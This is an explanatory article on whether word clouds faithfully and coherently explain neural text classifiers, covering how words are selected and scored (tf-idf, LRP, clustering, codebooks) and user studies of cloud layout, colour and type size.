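# Word clouds as explanations of text classifiers: can people tell what the words have in common?

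## What these word clouds show and what they are meant to tell

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a restaurant review, or "sport" or "business" for a news story. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which turn the text into a long row of numbers and compute the class from that row. Nobody can tell what any one number stands for just by looking at it. One way to find out is to collect the words that push the number up, show them as a word cloud, and ask a person what they have in common. A word cloud is a picture of a set of words in which type size usually shows a weight, such as how often a word occurs or how much it affects the model's output. Researchers then take the person's answer, such as "these are all words of affection", as evidence of what the model has learned.

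Word clouds are easy to make and look at, but a person's answer about what the words have in common is harder to interpret. A small invented example helps show what such an answer is evidence of.

### A feature of a review classifier

Suppose an engineer trains a neural network on restaurant reviews. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, a framework for debugging classifiers with word clouds, divide such a network into two parts. The first part computes a list of features from the review. A feature is one internal quantity of the model that rises and falls with the input; it might stand at 3 for one review and at 0 for the next. The second part multiplies each feature by one weight per class, adds up the results and converts the totals into probabilities:

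p = softmax(W f + b)

Here f is the list of features, W the table of weights, b a constant for each class, and softmax a function that turns any list of totals into positive numbers that sum to one. The second part is easy to inspect because anyone can look up whether feature 17 counts towards "positive" or "negative". But we don't know what feature 17 responds to.

To find out, the engineer needs attribution scores, which measure how much each word of an input contributed to a prediction or, in this case, to a feature. She runs the training reviews through the network, scores their words for feature 17 by one of several methods, and displays the top scorers as a word cloud. The cloud contains "love my", "loves his" and "loved it". It shows pairs of words because this is a convolutional network, in which each feature comes from a filter that slides along the text and responds to short runs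 of words. "Love my" is the largest because it activates the feature most strongly. This example is invented, but Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues print a very similar real one.

### Three questions about one cloud

Most people who see this cloud would probably answer "affection" or "liking something". If they do, the cloud is coherent. Coherence is the degree to which people find that a set of words belongs together, and testing it only requires showing people the cloud. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), annotators judged concept clusters from the language model BERT. A concept cluster is a group of words whose internal representations lie close together in a model. The annotators saw each cluster as a cloud, with sentences from the dataset for context, and said whether it was meaningful, a question that doesn't concern what BERT does with the words.

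Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model uses, and readers cannot judge it from the cloud alone. With two classes, feature 17 affects the answer only through the difference between its two weights. If that difference is d and the feature's value is f, the feature multiplies the odds of "positive" by e^(d × f). The table shows this calculation for a review in which f is 3.

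| Weight for "positive" | Weight for "negative" | Effect on the odds of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.4 | multiplies them by about 11 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | none |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | divides them by about 11 |

The cloud is the same in all three rows because the engineer made it from the first part of the network, and the weights belong to the second. With equal weights, people still agree that the words express affection, but the classifier doesn't use that affection. With the signs reversed, the classifier treats affection as evidence of a bad review. This could happen if the training set is small and many of its complaints begin "I love my local place, but". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues discuss the reversed case. They add that the same cloud would suggest a problem in a classifier that sorts products into categories, because people love both their shoes and their records.

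Checking the weights does not catch every failure. Suppose the filter responds to any verb of feeling followed by a pronoun, and the training reviews contain "loved it" many times but never "hated it". The label "affection" then fits every phrase in the cloud, even though the feature also responds to other feelings. A new review with "hated it" would raise the feature's value and, under the weights in the top row, push the classifier towards "positive". Someone would discover this only by testing the network on phrases that are not in the cloud.

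A word cloud can also be faithful without being coherent, because one filter may detect more than one pattern, as earlier work cited in *FIND* found. If feature 17 responded to both "loved it" and "free parking", annotators might well call the cloud meaningless even though the classifier relied on both phrases. People's failure to see what the words have in common is therefore weak evidence that the classifier does not use them.

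People also use word clouds to predict what the model will do with a text. This is the most practical use, and it overlaps only partly with the other two. The convolutional networks in *FIND* had thirty features each, so a reader with one cloud knows nothing about the other twenty-nine. A reader can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. She might guess "positive" because she sees "loved it", while the model outputs "positive" because of "delicious" two sentences later. In a task with two equally common classes, tossing a coin would match the model half the time.

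Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, tested coherence, prediction and faithfulness separately. Their method assigns the words inside a language model to a fixed set of learned vectors and draws the words that share a vector as a cloud. Language models acting as judges ranked the method's concepts first for coherence in 66.7% of comparisons with rival methods. People correctly predicted the model's output from the visualisations 78% of the time, compared with 54% for an older clustering method. To test faithfulness, Garg and colleagues found the vector assigned to each sentence's most important word, removed that vector's direction from the sentence's internal representation and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell by 93% for RoBERTa on film reviews and by 1.6% for LLaMA-2-7B on news stories. So a method that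 did well on coherence and prediction found concepts that mattered far more in one setting than in the other.

Even the large drop needs careful interpretation, because the accuracy is that of a probe, a separate classifier that researchers train on a model's internal representations. It is therefore only indirect evidence about the model's own decision. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a probe shows that researchers can decode information from a model, but not whether the model uses it.

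### Clouds and highlighted texts

Many explanations of classifiers instead colour the words of a single text according to their attribution scores. Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, produced both kinds from 10,000 paragraphs of cancer research papers. They trained one classifier to recognise the type of cancer and another to recognise the section of the paper, and drew a cloud for each class. The cloud for results sections was full of references to tables and figures, while the one for discussion sections had phrases such as "our study". They also coloured one methods paragraph from a lung cancer paper twice, once for each classifier. Different words counted for and against the answer in the two versions.

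A highlight explains one decision and leaves each word in its sentence. In a review that begins "I wanted to love my meal here", a highlight on "love my" lets the reader see that the feature has responded to a complaint. In a word cloud, the reader cannot distinguish this use of "love my" from the sincere ones. However, the cloud shows what a feature responds to across a whole training set, which would otherwise take many highlighted reviews to work out.

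What a cloud shows also depends on whether it summarises a class or a single feature. Horn and colleagues drew clouds of whole classes, using scores that already include the classifier's weight for each word, so the scores reflect whether the classifier counts a word for or against the class. A cloud of a single feature may not reflect this, as the table above shows. Horn and colleagues warn that the scores are meaningless unless the classifier is fairly accurate (theirs reached 95% on cancer type and 89.8% on section). That is right for their purpose, which was to learn about the texts, but someone studying the classifier itself may want to see the weights even when it is inaccurate.

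### From tag clouds to classifiers

Word clouds existed before people used them to explain models. In 1976 the social psychologist Stanley Milgram asked people to name landmarks in Paris and made a map of the city in which the size of each name showed how many people had mentioned it. In the 2000s the photo site Flickr and the bookmarking site del.icio.us let users label items with tags, and displayed the tags in a block with the popular ones larger. These "tag clouds" also served as menus, since clicking a tag led to the items labeled with it.

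Wordle, a website by the IBM engineer Jonathan Feinberg, made decorative clouds from any text a user pasted in, not only from tags. According to Xconomy's *Weaving Words with Wordle*, newspapers used it on the candidates' speeches in the 2008 American presidential campaign. Feinberg had no great analytic ambitions for it, and wrote in his chapter *Wordle* that he had designed it for pleasure. *Participatory visualization with Wordle* (2009), a study of how people used it, found that the clouds had become a kind of medium of expression.

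A topic model is a statistical procedure that sorts the vocabulary of a collection into groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The groups have no names, so researchers print the leading words of each and leave the reader to work out the subject. Readers of Flickr's tags did not have to guess at a hidden category in this way. *An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs*, by Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues, reproduces a topic-model cloud from Topicrama, a text-analysis system that displays the words of up to four topics at a time.

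Clouds of words selected by classifiers serve the same purpose. In an early example, Horn and colleagues considered a dataset whose classes have names like "C1" to "C23", where a cloud saves someone from reading many documents to learn what a label means. In 2020, *FIND* used word clouds for single features inside the network, and the BERT study of 2022 used them for concept clusters.

### What tool builders and visualisation researchers expect

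People who build interpretability tools like word clouds because they are quick to read. Horn and colleagues wanted readers to survey the salient words of a class "at a glance". Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues wanted to show the whole model, because correcting a classifier one prediction at a time can make it worse overall. Someone who can see what each feature responds to can switch off a bad one directly. This is a sensible argument for showing features rather than single predictions, but a weaker one for showing them as clouds, since a plain list would display the same words. Horn and colleagues judged their clouds informative by looking at them themselves, and did not test them on readers.

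Visualisation researchers have been more critical of word clouds. Hearst and colleagues write that they remain popular "despite their well-documented deficiencies for analytic tasks". Felix, Franconeri and Bertini, in *Taking Word Clouds Apart* (2018), observe that users seem to have no major concerns about clouds, while several researchers and practitioners have complained about them. The users' confidence may be misplaced. Hearst and colleagues summarise a survey of 4,306 Wordle users in which about half did not understand what type size meant. Most of those users were also making clouds from text they had written or knew very well, whereas a person looking at the cloud of feature 17 does not know the text behind it.

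Word clouds are used in serious work despite these doubts. Hicke, Goenka and Alexander (2022), in *Word Clouds in the Wild*, collected more than 500 word clouds from journalism and the digital humanities, and found that 58% of the documents required readers to pick out groups of related words. Interpretability researchers want annotators to do something similar, but the reader's task is usually harder because a newspaper reader may have to separate several categories, while an annotator is looking for one.

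It is less clear than either camp suggests how far the sceptics' evidence applies to classifiers. In many of the discouraging experiments, people had to look up a particular word or compare frequencies, which nobody needs to do with the cloud for a classifier feature such as feature 17. Hearst and colleagues suggest that clouds may be better suited to summarising and understanding topics, and their experiments concern layouts that help with this.

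A complaint from journalism applies more directly. In a 2011 article for Nieman Lab, Jacob Harris, a software architect at *The New York Times*, compared reporters who look for patterns in word clouds to people reading tea leaves. He had made a cloud of what supporters of the conservative Tea Party movement felt about Barack Obama, and "like" was one of the two largest words, but the software had automatically dropped "don't".

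## Choosing which words go into the cloud

The engineer filled the cloud for feature 17 with the phrases that scored highest. To rank words, she first had to combine each word's many scores into one, because a word such as "good" may occur hundreds of times in the training reviews, and a neural network can respond to it differently each time. The way she combines the scores can alone change the category that a reader sees.

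### Counting, averaging and adding up

In this invented example, an attribution method has scored every occurrence of five words for the class "positive".

| Word | Occurrences | Mean attribution score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 900 | 0.02 | 18 |
| good | 400 | 0.10 | 40 |
| delicious | 150 | 0.50 | 75 |
| loved | 60 | 0.40 | 24 |
| sublime | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

Suppose the cloud has room for three words. The top three by count are "food", "good" and "delicious". "Food" is six times the size of "delicious", so many readers would say the cloud is about eating. The top three by mean score are "sublime", "delicious" and "loved", which looks like strong praise, although the largest word occurs only twice. The top three by sum are "delicious", "good" and "loved", which looks like more ordinary praise.

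The count describes only the texts, so it would be the same for a classifier that ignored all five words. The mean measures how strongly the classifier responds when a word occurs. The sum measures how much a word has contributed over the whole training set. This is probably closest to what people want from a summary of a classifier, although a very common word can reach a high sum with a tiny score. Ranking by the mean usually requires a minimum count to keep out rare words like "sublime", and the cloud then also depends on that minimum.

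Positive and negative scores can also partly cancel out. Suppose "good" scores 0.30 in 240 ordinary occurrences and −0.20 in the 160 that follow "not". The mean is 0.10, as in the table. The reader sees a mildly positive word, although the classifier distinguishes its two uses.

### Scoring words for a whole class

Horn and colleagues compared three ways of choosing words for a class. They first turned each document into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary:

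x(t, k) = tf(t, k) × log(N / N_t)

tf(t, k) is the normalised count of word t in document k, N is the number of documents, and N_t is the number of documents that contain the word. This product is called tf-idf. "The" occurs in nearly every document, so the logarithm is close to zero and the word ranks low.

The simplest of the three methods adds up these values over all the documents k of a class:

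r_tfidf(t) = Σ x(t, k)

This is a weighted version of the count in the example, and it has the same weakness. In the papers on lung cancer it selected "patients", which is frequent in some paragraphs but does not distinguish one type of cancer from another.

For the next method, Horn and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which has one weight w(t) per word for each class. They multiplied each tf-idf value by the weight before adding up:

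r_LRP(t) = Σ (w(t) × x(t, k) + b / T)

Here b is the classifier's constant for the class and T is the vocabulary size. The term b / T is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. This formula is a simple case of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, and its result corresponds to the sum in the example. Horn and colleagues decided against ranking words by their weights alone, because a classifier can give a large weight to a word that identifies the class clearly but occurs in very few documents. "Sublime" would be such a word. Ranking by the sum can place a word too high even if its weight is low. For lung cancer, "patients" still ranked fairly high with a low positive weight because its tf-idf values were so large.

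The last method only asks how many documents contain a word. TPR is the share of the class's documents that contain it. FPR is the mean of the same share over the other classes, plus one standard deviation. Horn and colleagues combined the difference between the two with their ratio:

diff = max(TPR − FPR, 0)

quot = (min(max(TPR / FPR, 1), 4) − 1) / 3

r_dist = (diff + quot) / 2

A small minimum for FPR prevents division by zero. The ratio helps pick out words that are rare overall but much more common in one class, such as the name of someone who has just entered the news. The difference separates words with the same quot. With an FPR of 5%, a word in 30% of the class's documents and a word in all of them both get the maximum quot of 1, but their final scores are 0.63 and 0.98. A word like "patients" that occurred in 60% of the class's documents, with an FPR of 55%, would score 0.04.

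Horn and colleagues recommend this last method for exploring a collection, since it is fast and works even when a class has few documents. However, it can select words for trivial reasons. In their news articles "Tuesday" peaked on Tuesdays, so a comparison of two periods can select it merely because one period has more Tuesdays. For understanding a classifier's decisions they recommend the LRP scores, the only one of the three methods that involves a classifier. The other two need just the texts and their labels, so they would produce the same clouds even if the classifier relied on entirely different words.

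These clouds show the top-ranking words, but Horn and colleagues do not state what determines each word's size. If size follows the LRP score, a word may be large because the classifier weighs it heavily or because it is common, and the reader can't tell which.

### Phrases that activate one filter

A cloud for a single feature needs a score for the feature rather than for the class. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues obtained it by running LRP backwards from the feature. Suppose a unit k in the network computes its value from n units in the layer below. The contribution of unit j is its value x_j times the connecting weight w_jk, plus an equal share of the constant b_k:

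z_jk = x_j × w_jk + b_k / n

LRP then divides the relevance R_k of the upper unit in proportion to these contributions:

R_j←k = z_jk / (ε + Σ z_j'k) × R_k

The sum runs over all n lower units, and ε is a tiny number (0.0000001 in *FIND*) that keeps the division stable. The same step repeats layer by layer down to the input, where each word is a vector of 300 numbers. A word's score is the sum of the relevance of those numbers. For example, if feature 17 has the value 3 for a review, that value might be split into scores of 2.4 for "love" and 0.6 for "my".

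A filter of width two computes a value for every pair of neighbouring words, but a step called max-pooling keeps only the highest value, so all the other words in the review score zero. For these networks, the procedure therefore amounts to noting which phrase max-pooling selected in each training text. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues collected these phrases for each feature and set each phrase's type size by the feature value it produced.

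A phrase's size in this cloud depends on the value it produces, not on how often it occurs. The network used fixed word vectors, so "love my" produces the same value wherever it occurs, and a phrase from one review can be larger than a phrase from fifty. This resembles the ranking by mean in the example. The cloud helps show what the filter is most sensitive to, but it shows little about what the filter usually responds to. Each text supplies only one phrase per feature, so the 500 restaurant reviews in one of the experiments supplied at most 500 candidates for each feature.

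The width of a filter also affects which words enter the cloud. The networks had ten filters each for phrases of two, three and four words, and a filter of width four contributes four words even if one of them accounts for nearly all the relevance. LRP would show this, but the cloud gives the whole phrase one size. A reader may then look for a category in words that appear only because they were next to the important one.

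This approach worked less well for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried it on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions. Its features can be positive or negative, so the team drew two clouds for each feature. One contained the three words with the highest positive scores from each training text, and the other contained the three with the most negative scores.

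They then switched off features that crowd workers had rated by looking at the word clouds. If the clouds were accurate, removing the ten best-rated features should have hurt the network most. On restaurant reviews, removing them lowered macro F1 (a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight) only from 0.799 to 0.798, while removing ten features with middling ratings lowered it to 0.785. On product reviews, the order was as expected, but the gap was just 0.005.

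Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the clouds did not represent the features accurately. This is plausible because a two-word phrase fully determines the output of a filter of width two, while three words taken from a review do not determine the state of a recurrent network. However, they found that removing twenty of the thirty features lowered macro F1 on the restaurant reviews by less than 0.05. If the features largely duplicate one another, removing any ten of them is a poor test of the clouds. The experiment shows that the method failed to carry over, but not how much of the failure was due to the choice of words.

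### Clusters of word representations

BERT and other transformers compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, and that vector depends on the rest of the sentence. Researchers group these vectors into concept clusters without scoring any words.

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* does this with a method called agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Every occurrence starts as a cluster of its own, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters until a chosen number remains. Ward's criterion decides which two: it picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total variance within clusters. For clusters A and B with centres m_A and m_B, the added amount (as a sum of squared distances) is

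cost(A, B) = |A| × |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of occurrences. Suppose three occurrences lie on a line at positions 1, 2 and 6. Merging the first two costs 0.5, and adding the third to them costs 13.5, so the first two merge first. Size matters as well as distance. Two clusters of fifty occurrences cost fifty times as much to merge as two single occurrences the same distance apart, so the method tends to avoid building a few enormous clusters.

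The researcher chooses the number of clusters. The BERT team settled on 1,000, because with fewer they got many clusters of more than 1,000 tokens, and with more they got many that contained fewer than five different words. Two standard techniques for choosing the number gave unreliable results. The choice affects what a reader will say about a cloud. For example, one of the 1,000 clusters contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and another contained decimal numbers used as sums of money. The two were siblings in the hierarchy, so with few enough clusters they would have merged into one cloud of decimal numbers, and readers would have had no distinction to find.

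*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), a later study by largely the same group, reports consistent results with other numbers of clusters. But those results concern how clusters match linguistic categories, such as parts of speech, and can stay the same overall while the words in a particular cloud change.

Memory limits also strongly affected which words could appear. Clustering 200,000 vectors with Ward's criterion takes about 400 gigabytes of memory, so the team cut 5 million tokens of news text to about 210,000. They dropped words that occurred only once or more than ten times, as well as closed-class (grammatical) words such as "the" and "of". The most common content words in the news are therefore missing from every cloud.

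Type size shows how often a word occurs in the cluster, but after this filtering no word can occur more than ten times, so the sizes compare only small counts. Size also doesn't show how central a word is to its cluster, so a word at the edge that occurs eight times appears larger than one at the centre that occurs twice.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) describes LACOAT, a method that connects such clusters to individual predictions by finding the words that mattered most for a prediction and showing the clusters they belong to. LACOAT uses at most 20 occurrences of a word, and when Garg and colleagues reimplemented it, they dropped words that occurred fewer than five times. Their version could therefore include up to 20 occurrences of a word that occurs 4,000 times, which would be absent from the BERT clouds, but would exclude a word with three occurrences, which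 could appear in the BERT clouds.

### Words that share a codebook vector

Garg and colleagues call their set of learned vectors a codebook, and it has 400 entries. For BERT and RoBERTa, their method, CLVQ-VAE, takes a word's representation at layer 8, adjusts it slightly to give z, and finds the nearest codebook vector:

j* = argmin_j ‖z − e_j‖

A second network then tries to reconstruct the word's representation at layer 12. Training minimises the error of this reconstruction, plus a smaller penalty for the distance between z and its codebook vector e:

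loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + 0.1 × ‖z − e‖²

where y is the true representation at layer 12 and ŷ the reconstructed one. Ward's criterion groups occurrences that are similar at one layer, whereas the codebook should group those that the model treats similarly on the way to a later layer. The second network can also read the original layer-8 representations, however, so it doesn't have to rely on the codebook vectors alone.

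Choosing the size of the codebook raises the same difficulty as choosing the number of clusters. Garg and colleagues measured how evenly the method used the vectors. On film reviews, it in effect used about 139 of the 400 vectors in a codebook. With 50 vectors, unrelated groups of words had to share one, and with 1,200, the method in effect used only 15% of the vectors.

The word cloud for a prediction shows the training tokens that share a codebook vector with the most salient token in the sentence. The attribution method Layer Integrated Gradients identifies that salient token. It moves the input gradually from a neutral starting point to its actual value and adds up how much each token changes the score of the predicted class. For the sentence "the acting is superb from everyone involved", the cloud contained "outstanding", "fantastic", "awesome" and "magnificent".

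None of those four words occurs in the sentence. Attribution was used to choose the cloud but not to score the words in it, which are there because their representations lie near the same vector. A reader could easily assume that a large word had a large effect on the prediction, as it would in an LRP cloud. In their work on language models acting as judges, Garg and colleagues described a vector by listing its ten most frequent words. If a cloud sized words by frequency, a common word like "good" would appear much larger than "magnificent" even if "magnificent" lay much closer to the vector.

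BERT adds a special token to each input, and this token's representation stands for the whole sentence. Some codebook vectors mostly collect these tokens, which leaves almost no words to draw. For these vectors, Garg and colleagues gave the judges up to five example sentences, since a cloud of the few remaining words would misrepresent what the vector had collected.

They handled sparse autoencoders in the same way. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a representation as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one token. Theirs had 24,576 features for BERT and RoBERTa. They described these features to the judges with frequent words or example sentences, and left them out of the study in which people looked at word clouds. A token belongs to one codebook vector but can activate many features by different amounts, so drawing clouds for features would also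 require deciding how much activation is enough to include a word, and whether the word's size should show its activation or its frequency.

### What the selection leaves out

Word clouds leave out word order. This loses nothing that the linear classifier of Horn and colleagues used, because that classifier receives a list of words without their order. The loss can matter for BERT, which does have access to the order. In 35 of the 1,000 BERT clusters, at least 90% of the tokens were the first word of a sentence. A reader of one of these clouds might see a set of surnames but couldn't tell from the cloud that most of them began sentences.

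Word clouds also leave out context. The clouds for percentages and for sums of money look almost identical, although the model had separated the two kinds of number, because they omit the "percent" or "million dollars" that followed each number. The same word can also appear in two clouds with opposite meanings for the classifier, as an example from Garg and colleagues shows. In a review that called a thriller too serious to work as comic entertainment, "entertainment" mapped to a vector for which 91% of the tokens came from negative reviews. In a review that praised the director Quentin Tarantino for "over-the-top entertainment", it mapped to another vector, for which 97% of the tokens came from positive reviews.

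Most of these methods remove negation at some step. "Not" occurs in so many documents that its tf-idf value is low, and it usually counts as a closed-class word, so the BERT team's filter would drop it. Horn and colleagues kept a two-word phrase together if its count, divided by the count of its more frequent word, was above a threshold such as 0.1. This works for "Memphis Grizzlies", the name of a basketball team, but a phrase with "not" will rarely pass. If "not" occurs 5,000 times and "not good" 100 times, the phrase scores 0.02 and the cloud shows "good" by itself. A convolutional filter of width two can detect "not good", but in "not really good" it covers only "not really" or "really good".

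In one example from the study by Garg and colleagues, a reviewer wrote that a film "isn't so bad" but could have been better, and the model wrongly classified the review as positive. The cloud contained "fine", "enjoyed", "decent" and "good". These words fit the model's mistake well, but readers couldn't tell from them that the phrase behind it was a negated "bad".

Evidence against a class rarely gets into the cloud either. The LRP scores of Horn and colleagues can be negative, and "breast cancer" counted against the class of lung cancer papers, but a cloud of the highest scores leaves such words out. Even a second cloud for the lowest scores would be incomplete, because the scores are summed only over the class's own documents. If "mammography" never occurs in a lung cancer paper, its tf-idf value is zero in all of them and its score is practically zero, however strongly the classifier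 would count the word against lung cancer in a new text. Max-pooling has a similar effect in a convolutional network, because it keeps only a filter's highest value in each text. *FIND* cites earlier work which found that filters can also suppress phrases, but a phrase that lowers a filter's value will almost never produce the highest one.

If feature 17 responds to both "loved it" and "free parking", the second phrase can be missing from the cloud for the same reason. Suppose "loved it" produces a value of 3 and "free parking" a value of 1.2. In a review with both phrases, max-pooling selects only "loved it". "Free parking" can enter the cloud from other reviews, but at 40% of the size of "loved it", and it won't appear at all if fifty ways of saying "loved it" fill a cloud with room for fifty phrases. The cloud would then make the feature look more coherent than it is.

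## How size, position and colour affect whether readers find the category

Even if "loved it" and "free parking" both appear in the cloud for feature 17, the reader still has to notice that they belong to different groups. Standard word cloud software makes this harder because it puts each word wherever there is room. Hearst and colleagues measured how much this layout hinders readers, and how much it helps to give the words of a category a shared place or colour.

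### Naming five hidden categories

Their task resembles the party game Taboo. Participants see five clue words, such as "menu waiter dishes tablecloth bill", and have to name the category ("restaurant") without using any word on the screen. Each set of clues has a known answer, which makes responses easier to score consistently than summaries in people's own words. Summarising a cloud would be closer to normal use, but the answers vary widely.

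Hearst and colleagues chose categories by consulting children's vocabulary lists and testing clue words on crowd workers. They kept 60 categories, each guessed by at least 90% of the workers. When workers saw the clues for one of these categories at a time, they named it correctly 94% of the time on average.

The experiments were harder because each display mixed the clues for five categories, 25 words in all. Participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had 15 seconds to type as many of the five category names as they could. Each person saw 12 displays, and Hearst and colleagues discarded the results of anyone who averaged fewer than 0.8 correct names per display.

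The first experiment used only black words. It compared a layout with one category per column to a layout from the Wordle website that mixed the categories. The stated number of participants is 36, but the group sizes add up to 57, which also fits the number of answers to a later preference question. On average, people named 1.37 fewer categories with the Wordle layout than with the columns. The gap was 1.03 when all words were the same size and 1.71 when the sizes varied.

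The sizes in this experiment were random. In each category, one word was 1.4 times the standard size, one was 1.2 times, two were standard and one was 0.7 times. Although these sizes carried no information, they raised the score in the columns by 0.43. They lowered it by 0.25 in the Wordle layout, but that drop may be due to chance. The gain in the columns is hard to explain and did not reappear in a smaller eye-tracking study with similar displays, so it may not be reliable.

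The second experiment, with 53 people, added colour. Participants saw the Wordle layout in black, the same layout with one colour per category, and coloured columns. In the third experiment, with 48 people, a packed layout replaced the black Wordle. It kept the words of each category together and gave them one colour, but left no gaps between categories. The table shows how many of the five categories people named on average. It includes the eye-tracking study, where people spoke their answers instead of typing them.

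| Layout | Eye-tracking study (10 people, 10 seconds) | Second experiment (53 people, 15 seconds) | Third experiment (48 people, 15 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black columns, one type size | 4.0 | – | – |
| Black columns, several sizes | 3.9 | – | – |
| Coloured columns | – | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Packed layout, grouped and coloured | – | – | 3.32 |
| Wordle, coloured by category | – | 2.83 | 2.98 |
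| Wordle, black | 2.1 | 1.54 | – |

In the second experiment, colour alone raised the score by 1.28, and moving the words into columns added another 0.60, so about two thirds of the total gain came from colour. However, participants had first worked through practice displays that taught them that each colour stood for a category. Readers without this training would probably gain less from a coloured cloud.

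Readers did almost as well with the packed layout as with the columns. The estimated difference was 0.12 categories (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.31), so white space may add little once the words of a category are close together and have the same colour. However, type sizes also varied more in the packed layout than in the columns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of white space.

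In the fourth experiment, crowd workers imagined that they were considering a biology course and rated four displays of its contents from 1 to 7. They did not have to name a category. The two displays that separated the topics with white space, one in columns and one in a circle, got the highest ratings for readability and informativeness. The packed layout came next, at about 4.5 on most measures. A typical word cloud came last on everything except engagement, where the four displays were practically equal. The engagement ratings count against the usual defence of word clouds, that people enjoy looking at them. But the workers were rating an imagined advertisement, and Hearst and colleagues note that people might answer differently in a more playful setting.

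### Why grouping helps

The eye-tracking study suggests an explanation. In the columns, people moved their eyes to another word of the same category a little more than twice as often as to a word of a different one. In the Wordle layout, they did so only 0.24 times as often. Random jumps would give a ratio of 0.2, because 4 of the other 24 words share a given word's category and 20 do not. Readers of the Wordle layout therefore moved almost as if they didn't know which words belonged together. To arrive at the category "restaurant", they had to remember "waiter" while reading words from four other categories.

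People also had too little time to read every word. Each display had 25 words, and in ten seconds people looked at 17.5 on average, counting returns to the same word. With columns, a reader can presumably guess a category from three of its words and move on to the next column, whereas in a mixed layout she doesn't know which words she can skip.

Readers need to see where a group begins and ends. Hearst and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lohmann and colleagues, in which 12 people looked for words on a given topic. One layout put each theme in its own quarter of the display, but without colours or gaps to mark the borders. People were fastest with this layout, though not significantly faster than with a circular one, and some did not notice that the words were arranged by theme.

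Few published word clouds use position or colour to help readers find groups of words, even though readers have to find such groups in many of them. In the survey by Hicke and colleagues, only 7% of the documents used position to show qualitative information such as a word's topic, and 10% used colour for it. Over half used colour just for decoration.

### How far this applies to classifiers

The main limit, which Hearst and colleagues acknowledge, is that their categories were distinct and every clue word pointed to its category. The words that activate a classifier's feature may overlap in meaning, include unrelated words or have no single name that covers them all. The researchers expect grouping to help with overlapping categories too, but did not test this. They also cite research in which people found automatically generated clusters harder to understand than categories made by humans.

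The number of categories also matters. Accuracy for a single category was 94%, equivalent to 4.7 out of 5, compared with about 3.4 for the best mixed display in the timed experiments on Mechanical Turk. If a feature responds to one kind of phrase, the layout has nothing to separate, so most of the benefit that Hearst and colleagues measured doesn't apply. The layout should help more with a feature that responds to both affection and parking, but the engineer doesn't know in advance which features respond to more than one kind of phrase.

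Felix and colleagues tested something closer to the usual case of one category per cloud. They showed 150 people sets of 24 words, each taken from reviews of one medical specialty, and gave them ten seconds to pick the specialty from four options. Each person saw word importance shown in one of five ways: type size, colour intensity, bars, circles or plain numbers. Accuracy was so similar across the five that Felix and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about which was best. In a pilot without a time limit, people did well with all of them. The design of a cloud may therefore matter much less to an annotator with unlimited time than to the participants in these timed experiments.

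Felix and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Eric Alexander and Michael Gleicher that used topics from a topic model trained on news articles. People named each topic and judged whether other words belonged to it. It made no difference whether they saw a word cloud or a list in order of frequency. This is probably the most relevant result for classifiers, because a model had chosen the words and nobody had made sure that the topics were easy to guess.

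Grouping also had weaker effects in a test with real reviews. In *ReCloud*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues drew clouds of Yelp restaurant reviews. Their software placed words close together if they were often linked grammatically, as "delicious" and "sushi" are in "the sushi is delicious". Fifteen people used these clouds, clouds with a random layout, and the plain text of the reviews.

When people chose between two good restaurants, they were fastest with the grouped clouds. The test on these times compared all three formats together and gave a borderline result (p = 0.05), so it doesn't establish that grouped clouds were faster than random ones. Format had no significant effect on the time people took to choose between a good restaurant and a bad one, or to list a restaurant's features. Eight participants had a limit of two minutes for listing features, and they found the grouped clouds less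 mentally demanding than the random ones. (The discussion in *ReCloud* reports the opposite, apparently by mistake.)

The grouped clouds were also in colour and the random ones in black and white, so the study cannot separate the effect of grouping from that of colour. It also grouped words that do not belong to one category, such as "delicious" and "sushi". This helps a reader work out what customers thought of the sushi by restoring some of the context a cloud normally loses, but it could make a shared category harder to see if "delicious" ends up far from "tasty".

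### What readers make of type size

Many of the Wordle users in the survey mentioned earlier did not know what type size meant, and a significant share thought the colours had a meaning, although Wordle assigned them arbitrarily. These users had chosen to use the tool. Annotators who look at word clouds for a classifier may be even less certain, since size can stand for frequency in one cloud and for a feature's value in another.

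Even readers who know what size stands for can misjudge it. According to *Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds*, software usually makes letter height proportional to a word's frequency, so a word twice as frequent covers four times the area. In the earlier example, "food" was six times as frequent as "delicious", so its letters would be six times as tall and cover about 36 times the area. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2017) describe Wordle's scaling as linear and square-root scaling as typical of word clouds. With the square root, the letters of "food" would be about 2.4 times as tall, and the areas would match the counts much better.

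The shape of a word also affects how accurately people judge its type size. *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding* (Alexander, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of experiments with 301 people in total. In most of them, participants saw a cloud with two highlighted words and clicked on the one in larger type. In one experiment with English words, when the sizes differed by 5%, people were right 99% of the time if the word in larger type was also longer, but 87% of the time if it was shorter. When the sizes differed by 15%, they were right 99% of the time in both cases.

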